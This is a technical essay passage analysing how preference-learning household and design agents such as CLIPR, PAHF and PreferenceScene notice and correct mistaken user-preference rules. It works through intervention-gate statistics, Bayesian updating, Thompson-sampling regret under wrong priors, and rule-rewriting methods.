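After the change in the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did 9 points worse than the agent with no memory. Liang and colleagues give the example of Avery, who liked herbal tea at first and then switched to coffee. When Avery asked for a favourite drink, the agent found its note about herbal tea, reasoned that the request was clear, and brought the tea. It did the same in the final test. Across phase 3, such agents rarely asked questions even though they were consistently wrong.

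Corrections fixed most of this. The agent that relied on them alone reached 68.3% in the household tasks, and adding questions raised the score by only half a point, less than the standard error of either score. (In their discussion, Liang and colleagues give 67.9% and 70.5% as the scores after the change, but their table lists these as the scores before it.) Questions helped more in phase 1, when the agent's memory was empty and asking prevented wrong first guesses.

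In shopping, by contrast, the agent that could only ask questions rose from 34.4% to 56.0%. A likely reason is that a product had to suit the user on every listed feature, typically three, and the notes often didn't cover at least one of them, which gave the agent a reason to ask. If so, a wrong memory prevents questions mainly when it appears complete. Gaps in the notes can't be the whole explanation, though, because every agent with a memory improved by more than 20 points in shopping.

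A stronger model improved the results from corrections but not from questions. With corrections alone, the household agent reached 77.1% after the change when it used GPT-4.1, compared with 68.3% when it used GPT-4o. With questions alone, it reached 35.1% with GPT-4.1, about the same as with GPT-4o. The stronger model was no better at recognizing that its notes might be wrong. Both models are old by now, and a newer one might ask questions more often.

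The household figures also give a rough estimate of how much of the gap PAHF closed after the preferences changed. The agent that could only ask scored 35.7%, which can serve as the score for an agent whose wrong memory nobody corrects. PAHF's 70.5% before the change can serve as the score for a well-informed agent. PAHF scored 68.8% after the change, so it closed (68.8 − 35.7) ÷ (70.5 − 35.7), or 95%, of the gap. The true share may be lower because the new preferences seem easier to guess. The agent with no memory scored 44.8% on them and 32.3% on the old ones. An agent that learned the new preferences from scratch might therefore have scored above 70.5%, but Liang and colleagues didn't run one.

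The simulated users also made the errors easy to spot, because they corrected every mistake and, in the printed examples, announced that something had changed. Avery, for example, tells one agent that it might not know about the switch to coffee. PAHF's prompts include a test that looks for phrases such as "used to like" or "changed my mind". If the agent recorded a preference wrongly in the first place, the user has no change to announce and might just say "I don't like hot drinks". PAHF may handle that equally well, but this experiment doesn't test it.

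### How CLIPR's intervention gate works

PAHF can respond to every correction. CLIPR receives the right answer after each decision, but its gate depends only on accuracy over whole batches, so the user doesn't have to answer a question after every isolated mistake.

After each batch, CLIPR adds the batch's accuracy to a history. At each check, the gate fires if

mean accuracy in the history − accuracy of the current batch > α × standard deviation of the history

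α sets how unusually bad a batch must be to trigger the gate, and Hyk and Saisubramanian use 1.5 in their main tests. The gate also fires whenever the history contains fewer than two batches, because a single batch has no spread to measure. A language model then uses the batch's overall accuracy to decide whether to investigate the failures. If it decides not to, the user isn't told about them.

Suppose an agent gets 80% right in each of four batches and then 30% in the fifth. The mean is 70% and the standard deviation is 20 points. The last batch is 40 points below the mean, which is more than 1.5 standard deviations (30 points), so the gate fires.

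### Steady failure looks normal

Hyk and Saisubramanian don't discuss how the gate behaves when accuracy is low from the start. The results below are derived from their published pseudocode, assuming the gate checks after every batch.

Suppose an agent with negated rules gets 10% right in every batch. The gate fires after the first batch because the history is too short. If the question that follows leads to no improvement, accuracy in the second batch is also 10%. The mean is now 10% and the standard deviation is zero, so the gate fires only if accuracy falls below the mean. Accuracy stays at 10%, so the agent can continue like this indefinitely. Lowering α makes no difference, because α is multiplied by a standard deviation of zero.

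Now suppose the first question does help, and accuracy rises to 45% and stays there. The history is then 10%, 45%, 45%, and the latest batch is above the mean of 33.3%, so by this measure the agent is doing better than usual. On the AmbiK requests, though, 45% is worse than the 50.3% that an agent with no rules gets right. The early failure also makes later trouble harder to detect, because it increases the standard deviation. A fourth batch at 0% would be only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the gate still wouldn't fire.

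There is also a stretch when the gate can't fire at all, whatever happens. The current batch is already in the history when the gate makes its comparison, so a terrible batch lowers the mean and widens the spread that it has to stand out from. Suppose the worst of *n* batches lies a distance *D* below the mean. The other *n* − 1 batches must then lie above the mean by *D* in total. The spread is smallest when they share this equally, at *D*/(*n* − 1) each, which makes the variance

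(*D*² + (*n* − 1) × (*D*/(*n* − 1))²) ÷ *n* = *D*²/(*n* − 1)

The standard deviation is therefore at least *D*/√(*n* − 1), so no batch can be more than √(*n* − 1) standard deviations below the mean.

| Batches in the history | Furthest possible drop, in standard deviations | Can the gate fire at α = 1.5? | At α = 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not defined | Always fires | Always fires |
| 2 | 1.00 | No | No |
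| 3 | 1.41 | No | No |
| 4 | 1.73 | Yes | No |
| 7 | 2.45 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 2.65 | Yes | Yes |

With batches of ten, the agent can ask once after 10 decisions and not again before 40. Hyk and Saisubramanian used the second setting, α = 2.5, when they tested bad starting rules on KitchenAmbig. In a full run of eleven checks, the gate could then fire only at the first check and the last four, so an agent with seven reversed preferences would have at most five chances to ask about them.

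These limits use the population standard deviation, which divides by *n*. If CLIPR's code divides by *n* − 1 instead, as many statistics programs do, the gate's delay is one batch longer in each case.

### Chance and the gate

Accuracy varies from batch to batch, so even an agent with consistently bad rules could trigger the gate by luck. With batches of ten requests, an agent with a true accuracy of 10% has about a 5% chance of triggering it at the fourth check, for example by getting one request right in each of three batches and none in the next.

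Once the history is long, an unlucky batch can no longer set off the gate for this agent. The standard deviation settles at about 9.5 points, so a batch would have to score about 14 points (1.5 standard deviations) below the mean. Since the mean is only 10%, even a batch with no right answers isn't low enough. The next table gives the long-run chance that a check sets off the gate when an agent's true accuracy never changes, assuming batches of ten, α = 1.5, and requests that are all equally hard.

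| True accuracy | Chance that the gate fires at a given check |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 45% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 83% | 7% |

The chance of triggering an investigation has little to do with how good the rules are, and it rises and falls unevenly because accuracy in a batch of ten moves in steps of ten percentage points. An agent that had a proper interview would trigger an investigation by chance about once in 14 checks, while an agent that is wrong nine times out of ten would never trigger one.

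The gate is better suited to detecting changes in a user's tastes than to finding mistakes left over from the interview, which is what CLIPR relies on it to do. When tastes change after months of good service, accuracy drops suddenly, and the gate has a stable history to compare the drop with. Mistakes from the interview are present from the first batch, so they cause a drop only if the user's requests change. For example, a reversed rule about snacks does no harm while the user asks only for drinks. When the user starts asking for snacks, accuracy will fall, and the gate may then catch the mistake.

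This may be one reason CLIPR appears to recover only partially from negated rules. It can't fully explain why CLIPR improved less from negated rules than from an empty list, since CLIPR used the same gate in both cases.

Some details of the code could change these results. Hyk and Saisubramanian give a batch size of 10 in their prompts, but their algorithm requires batches no larger than the interval between checks, which is five on KitchenAmbig. In tidying, batches of 10 with a check every 25 decisions would put the first check at decision 50, when the history already has five batches, so the guaranteed first question would never happen. CLIPR did improve on its negated rules in tidying, so it probably used a different batch size there. The first version of the paper also calls the gate's measure of spread both a variance and a standard deviation. If the code uses the variance, the gate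 is much more sensitive to small drops and could fire as early as the second batch, but it still wouldn't fire if accuracy stayed at exactly 10%.

### Two other triggers

The simplest alternative is a fixed target, such as having the gate fire whenever a batch scores below 75%. That would catch both the agent at 10% and the one at 45%, but the right target is hard to choose. Even after a proper interview, CLIPR gets only 47.8% right in tidying, so with a target of 75% a well-informed tidying agent would keep asking its user questions with little to gain. A target of 45% would suit tidying better, but it would miss a kitchen agent that does worse than one with no rules.

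Small batches cause false alarms too. An agent with a true accuracy of 83% gets seven or fewer right in nearly a quarter of batches of ten. Averaging over several batches would reduce these alarms, though the agent would take longer to react.

Another option is to check whether the rules are better than no rules. The model handles each batch twice, once with its rules and once without, and CLIPR compares both sets of choices with the right answers. This automatically sets a suitable standard for each task and quickly identifies the most harmful rules. Suppose that in each batch of ten, the model gets one answer right only with the rules and five others right only without them. After two batches the score is 2 against 10, and 12 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

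The comparison would also have revealed the problem with one household agent's outdated notes in Liang and colleagues' experiment. That agent, which could only ask questions, scored 35.7% with the notes, while the agent with no memory scored 44.8%.

This check works less well for partly repaired rules. On AmbiK, an agent that gets 45% of requests right is only about five points worse than one with no rules, and confirming a difference that small could take around 500 requests, more than the dataset has. An agent at 65% would pass despite getting about one request in three wrong. Comparing drinks, snacks and utensils separately could reveal a reversed rule that doesn't show in the overall score, but each comparison would be based on fewer requests.

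| Kitchen agent's accuracy | CLIPR's gate | Target of 75% | Comparison with no rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 10% | Fires at the first check, then almost never | Fires at practically every check | Detects the problem within about two batches |
| 10%, then steady 45% | Fires at the first check, later only by chance | Fires at nearly every check | May need hundreds of requests |
| Steady 65% | Fires at the first check, later only by chance | Fires at about three checks in four | Finds no problem |
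| Steady 83% | Fires at the first check, later only by chance | Fires at nearly one check in four | Finds no problem |

A designer could use both the comparison, to catch a list that does more harm than good, and a target, to keep the repair going after that. The comparison adds about one language model call per batch, because CLIPR's model handles ten requests at a time, and it requires no extra questions for the user. The target does take up the user's time, so it makes sense to base it on the accuracy that well-interviewed users get on the same kind of task.

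## How much feedback it takes to overturn a wrong belief

After an agent notices a problem and asks about it, it must decide how much to trust the reply. PAHF rewrites a note after a single correction, while CLIPR uses its language model to judge whether the answer calls for new rules. Neither system calculates how strongly a reply should count against the old rule, though the calculation is short and gives a standard for judging both.

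### Weighing replies against a rule

Let W mean that a rule is wrong, R that it is right, and D the reply the agent has just received. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possibility after the reply:

P(W | D) = P(D | W) × P(W) ÷ P(D)

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) ÷ P(D)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(D) and leaves the odds form of the rule:

P(W | D) ÷ P(R | D) = [P(D | W) ÷ P(D | R)] × [P(W) ÷ P(R)]

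After a reply, the odds that the rule is wrong are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reply if the rule is wrong divided by its probability if the rule is right.

Suppose an agent gives the rule "Always serve drinks hot" odds of 99 to 1 of being right, but the person wants cold drinks. The person's replies match their real preference 80% of the time. The rest of the time, they answer hastily or the agent mishears them. The reply "cold" is four times as likely if the rule is wrong (80% versus 20%), so each such reply multiplies the odds against the rule by four. If replies are right only 60% of the time, each "cold" multiplies the odds by just 1.5.

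| "Cold" replies in a row | Chance that the rule is wrong, replies 80% reliable | The same, replies 60% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 4% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 72% | 5% |
| 6 | 98% | 10% |
| 12 | Over 99.9% | 57% |
| 19 | Over 99.9% | 96% |

With the more reliable replies, the agent passes 50% at the fourth reply and 95% at the sixth. With the less reliable ones, it passes those thresholds at the 12th and 19th replies.

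Those counts assume that every reply goes against the rule. A mistaken "hot" cancels one "cold", so only the difference between the two matters. At 80% reliability, the difference grows by 0.6 per reply on average, and the agent needs about seven replies to pass even odds and ten to reach 95%. At 60% reliability, it grows by only 0.2 per reply, and the agent needs an average of about 60 replies to pass even odds and 95 to reach 95%. Unreliable replies delay the correction more than a strong prior does here. Raising the agent's initial odds from 99:1 to 9,999:1 increases the number of contrary replies it needs at 80% reliability from four to seven.

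The replies also have to be independent. If the person misunderstands a question and the agent repeats it word for word, the second answer adds almost no information. Asking in different words would help, and so would watching which drinks the person finishes.

An agent that starts at 99 to 1 and drops its rule after one reply is treating that reply as more than 99% reliable. This is reasonable when someone pushes a hot coffee away and says "I wanted a cold one". It is riskier with a vague remark, as Noh, Lee and Kang (2026) found in *PreferenceScene* when they fed false statements to a system that designs furnished 3D rooms. The system's language model keeps a plan with a value for each part of the room, such as pale oak planks for the floor, and rewrites the whole plan after each of three rounds of feedback. A simulated user, whose ten preferences are hidden from the system, comments on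 pictures of the room, and a separate model checks how many of those preferences the pictures match.

In some rounds, Noh and colleagues altered the feedback to request something the user did not want, such as a vase of flowers on a table meant to stay bare. When they did this in the first round, the next room's match on the affected preferences was 30 to 59 percentage points lower than with honest feedback, depending on the condition. By the final room, after two more rounds in which the user could object, the gap was 11 to 20 points. These figures are rough because each condition had only 13 to 39 such cases, but a single false statement clearly lowered the match, and later feedback only partly restored it.

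Quick updating helps an agent drop a wrong rule, but it also lets one mistaken reply overturn a correct rule. In the kitchen example, an agent that always follows the latest 80% reliable reply will hold the wrong belief a fifth of the time, however long it serves the person. An agent that waits for 95% confidence serves more hot coffee at first but makes fewer mistakes later.

### Preferences the agent cannot consider

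Feedback can overturn a wrong belief only if the agent gives the truth some probability to begin with. If it gives "wants cold drinks" a probability of zero, the odds in favour of cold start at zero, and multiplying them by any likelihood ratio leaves them there. Leaving a preference out of the *hypothesis space*, the set of profiles the agent can consider, has the same effect. The agent's probabilities must add up to 100%, so it divides them among the wrong hypotheses that remain.

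*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, an agent with a wrong model comes to confine its beliefs to a set called the asymptotic carrier as observations accumulate. This set depends on which hypotheses the prior allowed and on how the observations are actually distributed. It can contain several hypotheses, and the agent's beliefs need not settle within it.

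Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, describe the destination more concretely. Beliefs concentrate near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, among those the prior allows. For a true distribution P₀ and a hypothesis P, the divergence is

D = Σ P₀(x) × log[P₀(x) ÷ P(x)]

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. It measures how much worse, on average, the hypothesis predicts each observation than the truth does.

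Suppose the person wants cold drinks on warm days and hot drinks on cool ones, and 70% of days are warm. The agent has no hypothesis about the weather and considers only "wants cold 90% of the time" and "wants cold 20% of the time". Their divergences from the true 70% rate are 0.15 and 0.58, so the agent's beliefs move toward the 90% hypothesis. After 20 drinks, 14 of them cold, it favours that hypothesis by more than 5,000 to 1. It is now almost certain of a false hypothesis, and if it serves every drink cold, it will be wrong on 30% of days.

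If half the days are warm and the agent's two hypotheses are that the user chooses a cold drink 90% or 10% of the time, both are equally far from the truth. Each cold drink multiplies the odds of the 90% hypothesis by nine, and each hot drink divides them by nine. After 100 drinks, the cold and hot counts could easily differ by ten, making the odds about 3.5 billion to one. Over a long enough run, the difference keeps crossing zero, so the agent keeps swinging between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other. Very high confidence doesn't show that an agent has found the right rule, or even that it will keep the one it has.

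Reserving a little probability for other explanations can prevent this. Suppose the agent also gives 1% to "something else is going on", under which cold and hot are equally likely each time. If the first 20 drinks split evenly, that hypothesis becomes about 276 times as probable as the other two combined. The agent still wouldn't know that the weather matters, but it would have a reason to ask a new kind of question.

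An agent that writes its rules in plain language has no fixed list of hypotheses, because its language model can write a rule about anything at any time. Its designers can still restrict its options, and Noh and colleagues tested the effect of doing so. Before the first round, the model in PreferenceScene lists twelve candidate values for each aspect of the room. Six are its best guesses for this person and six are other common choices. In later rounds, it can pick a candidate or write a new value. In one variant, the researchers rejected every new value and left that aspect of the room unchanged.

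| Version (dining rooms and offices) | Match when the user's request states about half the preferences | Match when it only hints at them |
|---|---|---|
| First plan, no feedback | 64.0% | 40.6% |
| Three rounds of feedback, new values rejected | 64.0% | 48.4% |
| Three rounds of feedback, new values allowed | 67.1% | 56.5% |

Only about one in six values in the unrestricted final plans was new. But when plans could not include new values, feedback brought no average improvement if the request had stated about half the preferences, and about half the usual improvement if it had only hinted at them. In the first case, plans scored 3.1 points lower than they did without the restriction, which is close to the variation between repeated runs and could partly be chance. The 8.1-point drop in the second case is more convincing.

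The parallel with Berk's result is loose. The language model wasn't applying Bayes' rule, and when a value was rejected, the old one stayed in place, whereas a Bayesian agent would have moved to the nearest candidate. But the obstacle was the same, because the system had no way to adopt what the user wanted, even though the user could describe it.

### What a wrong belief costs while the agent acts

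So far, the agent has received replies no matter what it did. But often an agent can learn whether a user likes a drink only by serving it. If it wrongly believes the user dislikes the drink, it will serve it less often and get less evidence that the belief is wrong.

Researchers measure an agent's *regret*, the total reward it can expect to lose over *T* rounds by not always choosing the best action. If the person would gladly accept tea 60% of the time and water 50% of the time, each water adds 0.1 to the regret. One common way to choose actions is *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random each round according to its current probabilities, acts as if it were true, and updates on the result. An agent that assigns 1% probability to "this person likes tea" therefore serves tea about once in 100 rounds.

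Suppose the person accepts water half the time whether or not they like tea, so the agent learns nothing about tea by serving water. They accept tea 60% of the time if they like it and 40% if they don't, and this person does like it. When the agent's belief that they like tea is 1%, it waits 100 rounds on average before serving its first tea. If the person accepts, the belief rises to 1.5% and the average wait for the next tea falls to 67 rounds. If they refuse, the belief drops to 0.67% and the wait grows to about 150. Since the person accepts 60% of the time, the average wait over both outcomes is still 100 rounds.

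*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) proves that 1 divided by the agent's probability for the truth stays constant when averaged over all possible feedback. The agent's belief eventually recovers, but a few unlucky refusals early on can delay this for a very long time.

From this property, Liu and Li derive how much a bad prior can cost when there are two actions and two hypotheses. If *p* is the probability the agent first gives to the truth, and *p* is small, the worst-case regret is of order √(*T*/*p*). A rough argument explains the formula:

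1. While its belief stays near *p*, the agent tries the informative action about *pT* times in *T* rounds.
2. Detecting a difference of Δ between two acceptance rates takes about 1/Δ² trials, so the agent is likely to miss any difference smaller than about 1/√(*pT*).
3. Missing a difference of that size for *T* rounds costs about *T* × 1/√(*pT*), which equals √(*T*/*p*).

Lowering *p*, the prior probability of the true hypothesis, from 50% to 1% multiplies the worst-case regret by about seven. When the prior strongly favours the truth, the regret is of order √((1 − *p*)*T*). Ignoring constants, an agent that is 99% sure of the wrong hypothesis can incur 100 times as much regret as one that is 99% sure of the right one.

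The bounds establish how regret grows, but their constants are too loose to predict a kitchen agent's actual regret. For 1,000 rounds and a prior of 1%, the proofs put the worst-case regret between about 1 and several hundred thousand, even though an agent can't lose more than 1,000 drinks in that many rounds.

CLIPR avoids this trap in its experiments because a user who is served water can name tea in the feedback. An agent could easily fall into it if its user says nothing about a passable drink.

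According to *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2013), Thompson sampling's regret, averaged over users drawn from the agent's own prior, is at most 14√(*nK*) for any prior, with *n* rounds and *K* actions. This bound is less reassuring for users the agent considers rare. If the agent thinks that 1% of people like tea, tea drinkers count for only 1% of the average, so their heavy losses barely affect it.

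Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, drop the assumption that the agent's prior is correct and conclude that performance "degrades gracefully" as it gets worse. Over *H* rounds, a wrong prior costs Thompson sampling at most

2*H*² × ε × *B*

compared with using the right one. Here *B* is the largest possible gap in average reward between two actions. The other quantity, ε, is the total variation distance between the priors, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event.

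Suppose interviews reverse the preferences of 10% of users, an agent assumes they reverse 5%, and each correct drink is worth one point. Then ε is 0.05. Over three requests, the agent loses at most 0.9 points because of its mistaken prior. Over ten requests, the bound on the loss is 10 points, which is the maximum possible score, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Simchowitz and colleagues' bound guarantees nothing for a single person whose agent is 99% sure of the wrong rule, because ε is then 0.99. It covers small errors about a whole population of users, while Liu and Li's bound covers an individual about whom the agent starts out wrong. Simchowitz and colleagues also explain why a prior that gives the truth some tiny probability isn't enough. Such a prior ensures recovery in the very long run, but a news site may have only a few chances to recommend an article before a new reader leaves.

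An agent can also fail to correct a wrong belief because it trusts old data too much. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) tests an algorithm that starts with records from a related task and assumes that their averages are off by no more than a set margin. The best option gives an average reward of 0.6 and the next best gives 0.5. When the old average for the best option plus the margin stayed above 0.5, regret grew logarithmically, with each tenfold increase in rounds adding about the same amount. Otherwise, the algorithm chose the second-best option on almost every round, and regret grew in proportion to time. Regret was lower when the old records came from a learner that had mostly avoided the best option, because few observations then supported the mistaken belief.

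Good priors are valuable, so starting without any is not a solution. *ParetoBandit* (2026) describes a program that learns which of three language models should answer each request. With no spending limit, its regret over 1,824 requests was 55.0 when it started from past records and 87.0 when it started from scratch. To keep old evidence from dominating, the program multiplies the weight of everything it has learned by 0.997 after each request. It treats its past records as equivalent to 1,164 observations. At that rate, new observations outweigh the records after about 500 requests, if all the new observations bear on the same question. For a kitchen assistant that handles five requests a day, that would take more than three months.

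### When a reversed list is better than an empty one

An agent with a completely reversed list has less to learn than an agent with no list. Twelve either-or preferences, such as hot or cold drinks, can combine in 4,096 ways, and an agent with no list may need up to twelve answers to find the right combination. An agent with a completely reversed list needs to learn only that the list is reversed, and can then flip every rule. A list is no help if each rule has an even chance of being right.

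The advantage shrinks when a rule has more than two alternatives. Learning that Sprite isn't the user's favourite still leaves Coke, Pepsi and orange soda as possibilities.

A reversed list of rules helps an agent only if the agent can consider that the whole list might be reversed. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (2019) compares learners that start with a set of example decisions and then learn from feedback. When all the starting examples were misleading, the learner that ignored them did best. A learner that can't reverse misleading examples can only try to unlearn them. This may be why, in the first version of the CLIPR paper, CLIPR improved less when it started with negated rules than when it started with an empty list.

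An agent can consider that all its rules are backwards only if it gives that possibility some probability. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the entire interview came out reversed, perhaps because a program swapped "prefers" and "avoids" when it stored the answers. Otherwise, each rule has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The agent tests some rules and finds that all of them are wrong. The odds of reversal start at 1 to 19, and each wrong rule multiplies them by ten, because a rule is certain to be wrong if the interview was reversed and has a 10% chance of being wrong if it wasn't.

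| Rules tested, all wrong | Chance that the whole interview was reversed | Chance that any untested rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 34% | 41% |
| 2 | 84% | 86% |
| 3 | 98% | 98% |

After finding that three of its twelve rules are wrong, an agent should reverse the other nine without asking about them. If the interview really was reversed, all twelve will then be correct.

An agent that repairs rules one at a time sees the same three mistakes, corrects those three rules, and still gives each of the other nine a 14.5% chance of being wrong. If each request depends on one rule and all twelve come up equally often, the agent will now be right a quarter of the time, and it will have to discover the same failure separately in each of the nine remaining rules.

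The difference between an agent that considers whether the whole list is reversed and one that treats each rule separately is larger when replies are imperfect. If replies are 80% reliable, the chance of a contrary reply is 80% if the interview produced a reversed list and 26% otherwise, so each one multiplies the odds of reversal by only about three. The first agent needs six contrary replies, each about a different rule, to become 95% sure that the whole list is reversed. The second needs four contrary replies per rule to be equally sure, or 48 for the full list.

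The agent shouldn't define reversal too strictly. If it assumes that a reversed interview makes every rule wrong, a single right rule reduces the probability of reversal to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. This could easily happen with CLIPR's negated lists, which may contain a few rules that are right by accident. If the agent instead assumes that a reversed interview makes each rule wrong 95% of the time, three wrong rules still raise the probability of reversal to 98%, and one right rule after that lowers it only to about 71%.

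Real failures may also fall between total reversal and scattered mistakes. The agent might have misunderstood everything the person said about temperature and nothing about snacks. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a preference-learning system that shares evidence between related preferences, because testing each one separately would be slow. It measures how closely two preference dimensions are related by dividing the number of features they share by the total number of distinct features across both. Two dimensions with four features each, two of them shared, would score 2 ÷ 6, or one third. GUIDE uses this measure to judge whether the user has a firm constraint, a mild preference or neither, but an agent could also use it to decide which other rules to doubt after finding one reversed.

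Language models can, to some extent, apply feedback to matters the user hasn't raised. In Noh and colleagues' tests, the user left about a third of the hidden preferences unmentioned during a conversation. The PreferenceScene system matched 54.0% of these when the request had stated about half the preferences and 43.2% when it had only hinted at them. The best scores among the other systems tested were 44.4% and 37.6%. Part of that lead probably comes from PreferenceScene's ability to change more parts of the room, such as the lighting.

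The 5% in the example is invented. A real agent could estimate the figure from records of earlier users, which could also show which mistakes tend to occur together. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a task with six options in two groups of three, where the options in a group tended to be good or bad together. Each episode allowed only ten choices. One agent learned from earlier episodes how good each option usually was, and another also learned which options went together. The first agent's performance levelled off well below the second's. The second came close to matching an agent with the correct prior, but only after 5,000 episodes of exploration. A company with many users could collect that much experience, but an agent that knows only one household could not.

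Reversing a whole list is also risky, because the interview may have been fine. In the example with conclusive tests, there is still about a 2% chance of this after three wrong rules, and reversing the list would then turn an average of eight of the nine remaining rules from right to wrong. The agent could reduce this risk by asking the person directly whether it has their preferences backwards. If it asks after finding one wrong rule, a "yes" that is 80% reliable raises the chance that the list is backwards from 34% to 68%, and a second wrong rule raises it to 95%.

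## Rewriting the rules and checking the rewrite

Once an agent trusts a user's reply, it still has to use the reply to edit its rules. If a person answers "cold" to an agent with twelve rules, the agent must work out which rules the answer affects and how to reword them. It also needs a way to tell whether the new list serves the person better than the old one.

### One correction from start to finish

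Suppose an agent has three rules: "Always serve drinks hot, never cold", "Prefer tea to water" and "Choose fruit over crisps". The person wants cold drinks, likes tea a little better than water, and avoids caffeine after 2 pm. Their first ten requests are for four snacks and six drinks, two of the drinks after 2 pm.

1. The agent brings fruit four times, which is right, and hot tea six times. The person wanted iced tea four times and cold water twice, so the agent scores 4 out of 10.
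2. The model sees the score and decides to investigate. CLIPR's prompt tells it to focus on the most informative question. The temperature was wrong all six times, so it asks, "Do you like your drinks hot or cold?"
3. The person answers, "Cold, always."
4. The model judges whether this answer calls for an edit. If the person had said "It depends on my mood", it could have left the list alone.
5. The model writes out all three rules again, changing the first to "Always serve drinks cold, never hot".
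6. The verification gate tests the new list on the same ten requests. The agent now picks iced tea for all six drinks and is right four times, so it scores 8 out of 10. The new list replaces the old one.

The two afternoon mistakes remain, because the person didn't mention caffeine in their answer. To fix them, the agent needs to investigate again and ask whether the time of day matters. It could then change the second rule to "Prefer tea to water before 2 pm, and serve nothing with caffeine after that".

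### Deleting, reversing and qualifying

An agent can repair a wrong rule by deleting it, reversing it or adding a condition. The right repair depends on what the person chose before.

| Edit | Before | After | Past choices that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | "Always use a ceramic mug" | No rule about mugs | Ceramic and glass about equally often, with no pattern |
| Reverse | "Always serve drinks hot, never cold" | "Always serve drinks cold, never hot" | Cold every time |
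| Qualify | "Never serve caffeine" | "Never serve caffeine after 2 pm" | Tea before 2 pm, water afterwards |

Deleting a rule is the most cautious edit, but it can waste information. If the person always rejects hot drinks, an agent that only deletes its rule about them goes back to guessing. Reversing a rule can overcorrect. For example, "Never serve caffeine" would become "Always serve caffeine", and the person would get coffee even at 3 pm.

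An agent that qualifies a rule risks overfitting, because it can add exceptions until the rule matches every past decision. For example, "Serve drinks hot, except on Tuesdays" might fit last week's decisions perfectly. CLIPR limits this risk somewhat because, in the published pseudocode, the step that writes the new list receives the old rules, the question and the answer, but not the individual decisions.

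Adding a qualification to a rule can also delete part of it by accident. Hyk and Saisubramanian give an example in which an update replaces a general rule about choosing healthy options with one that tells the agent to choose drinks that are cold as well as healthy. The new rule is more precise about drinks but no longer covers snacks. Unless another rule covers them, the agent has lost a preference that the user never complained about.

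Sometimes a system should leave the rule unchanged. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns lasting rules from the corrections people give to coding agents. If a user who likes concise answers says "be detailed this time", the system follows the request but keeps the stored rule. It changes the rule if the user says "from now on, be more detailed".

TellOnce stores each rule with its scope, conditions and exceptions. It compares each correction with the existing rules before revising, replacing or adding a rule. The user's words must support every change, and TellOnce removes a requirement only if the user explicitly retracts it. These restrictions keep a model's guesses from overwriting good rules. They would also slow recovery from a fully reversed list, because an agent that had found three of twelve rules reversed couldn't flip the other nine until the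 user said something about them.

### Finding the rule at fault

Before it edits a rule, the agent has to find the one that caused the mistake. Researchers call this *credit assignment*. If an agent brings hot coffee at 3 pm and the user didn't want it, the cause could be its rule about temperature, its rule about caffeine, both, or a missing rule.

CLIPR leaves this to the language model, which reads the failed decisions beside the rules. The brief reasons the model gives for its choices could help, since those in the published sample cite rules by number. But the same sample includes the mistaken reason for serving iced tea at 3 pm, so a model's account of how it used a rule isn't always reliable. A more direct test would be to remove one rule at a time and repeat the failed decision. If the choice changes without the temperature rule, that rule influenced it. With twelve rules, this takes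 twelve extra trials for each batch of failures.

*SAGE* (Ran, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of credit assignment in another field, the planning of short video dramas. The SAGE system turns a screenplay into a storyboard, a shot-by-shot plan with camera angles and movements. It first compares screenplays with storyboards by professional directors and writes rules that would explain the directors' choices. Each rule has a condition, such as a shocked reaction during a heated exchange, and an instruction for that situation.

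SAGE then improves the rules over ten rounds. For every short passage of a screenplay, the model plans the shots and lists the rules it used. An evaluator compares the plan with the director's and describes each difference. SAGE combines the two records as follows:

- If the model used a rule about the aspect that went wrong, such as the camera angle, SAGE revises that rule.
- If it used no rule about that aspect, SAGE writes a new one.
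- If it never used a rule anywhere in the episode, SAGE removes that rule.

Ran and colleagues also ran a version without the lists of which rules were used. Its feedback showed which aspects of an episode had gone badly, but not which rules were responsible. Both versions started with the same rules and a quality score of 74.2 out of 100 on 18 test episodes.

| Version | Start | Best score | After ten rounds |
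|---|---|---|---|
| With credit assignment | 74.2 | 77.8, in round 5 | Held between 77.4 and 77.7 after round 5 |
| Without credit assignment | 74.2 | 75.4, in round 3 | 73.8 |

Without credit assignment, seven further rounds of edits undid the early gain and left the rules slightly worse than at the start. The best scores are slightly inflated because Ran and colleagues used the test episodes to pick each version's best round, but this doesn't affect the gap after ten rounds. The scores also come from a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, though when it and three directors rated the directors' own storyboards, it agreed with the directors about as well as they agreed with one another.

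Good initial rules still mattered more than repairing them later. The model scored 65.2 without rules. The initial rules added 9.0 points, and the later rounds added 3.6.

Some of SAGE's methods would need changing for a household agent. A rule about snacks may go unused for a week because the person asked only for drinks, and removing it for lack of use would lose a good rule. SAGE also changes at most 30% of its rules per round, to stop them swinging back and forth. An agent with twelve rules, all reversed, could therefore change only three per round and would need at least four rounds to fix them all.

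### How the verification gate treats good and bad lists

CLIPR's verification gate compares the new list with the old one on the decisions made since the last accepted change. It adopts the new list if

accuracy of the new list on those decisions ≥ accuracy of the old list on the same decisions

The new list therefore has to get at least as many of the ten decisions right as the old list did, whether that was all ten or only one.

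The table below gives the chance that a new list passes a test of ten decisions, assuming the list gets each request right with the same probability, independently of the other requests and of how the old list did on them.

| Old list's score | New list right 25% of the time | 50% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 10 | 94% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 out of 10 | 8% | 62% | 95% | 99% |
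| 8 out of 10 | 0.04% | 5% | 38% | 68% |
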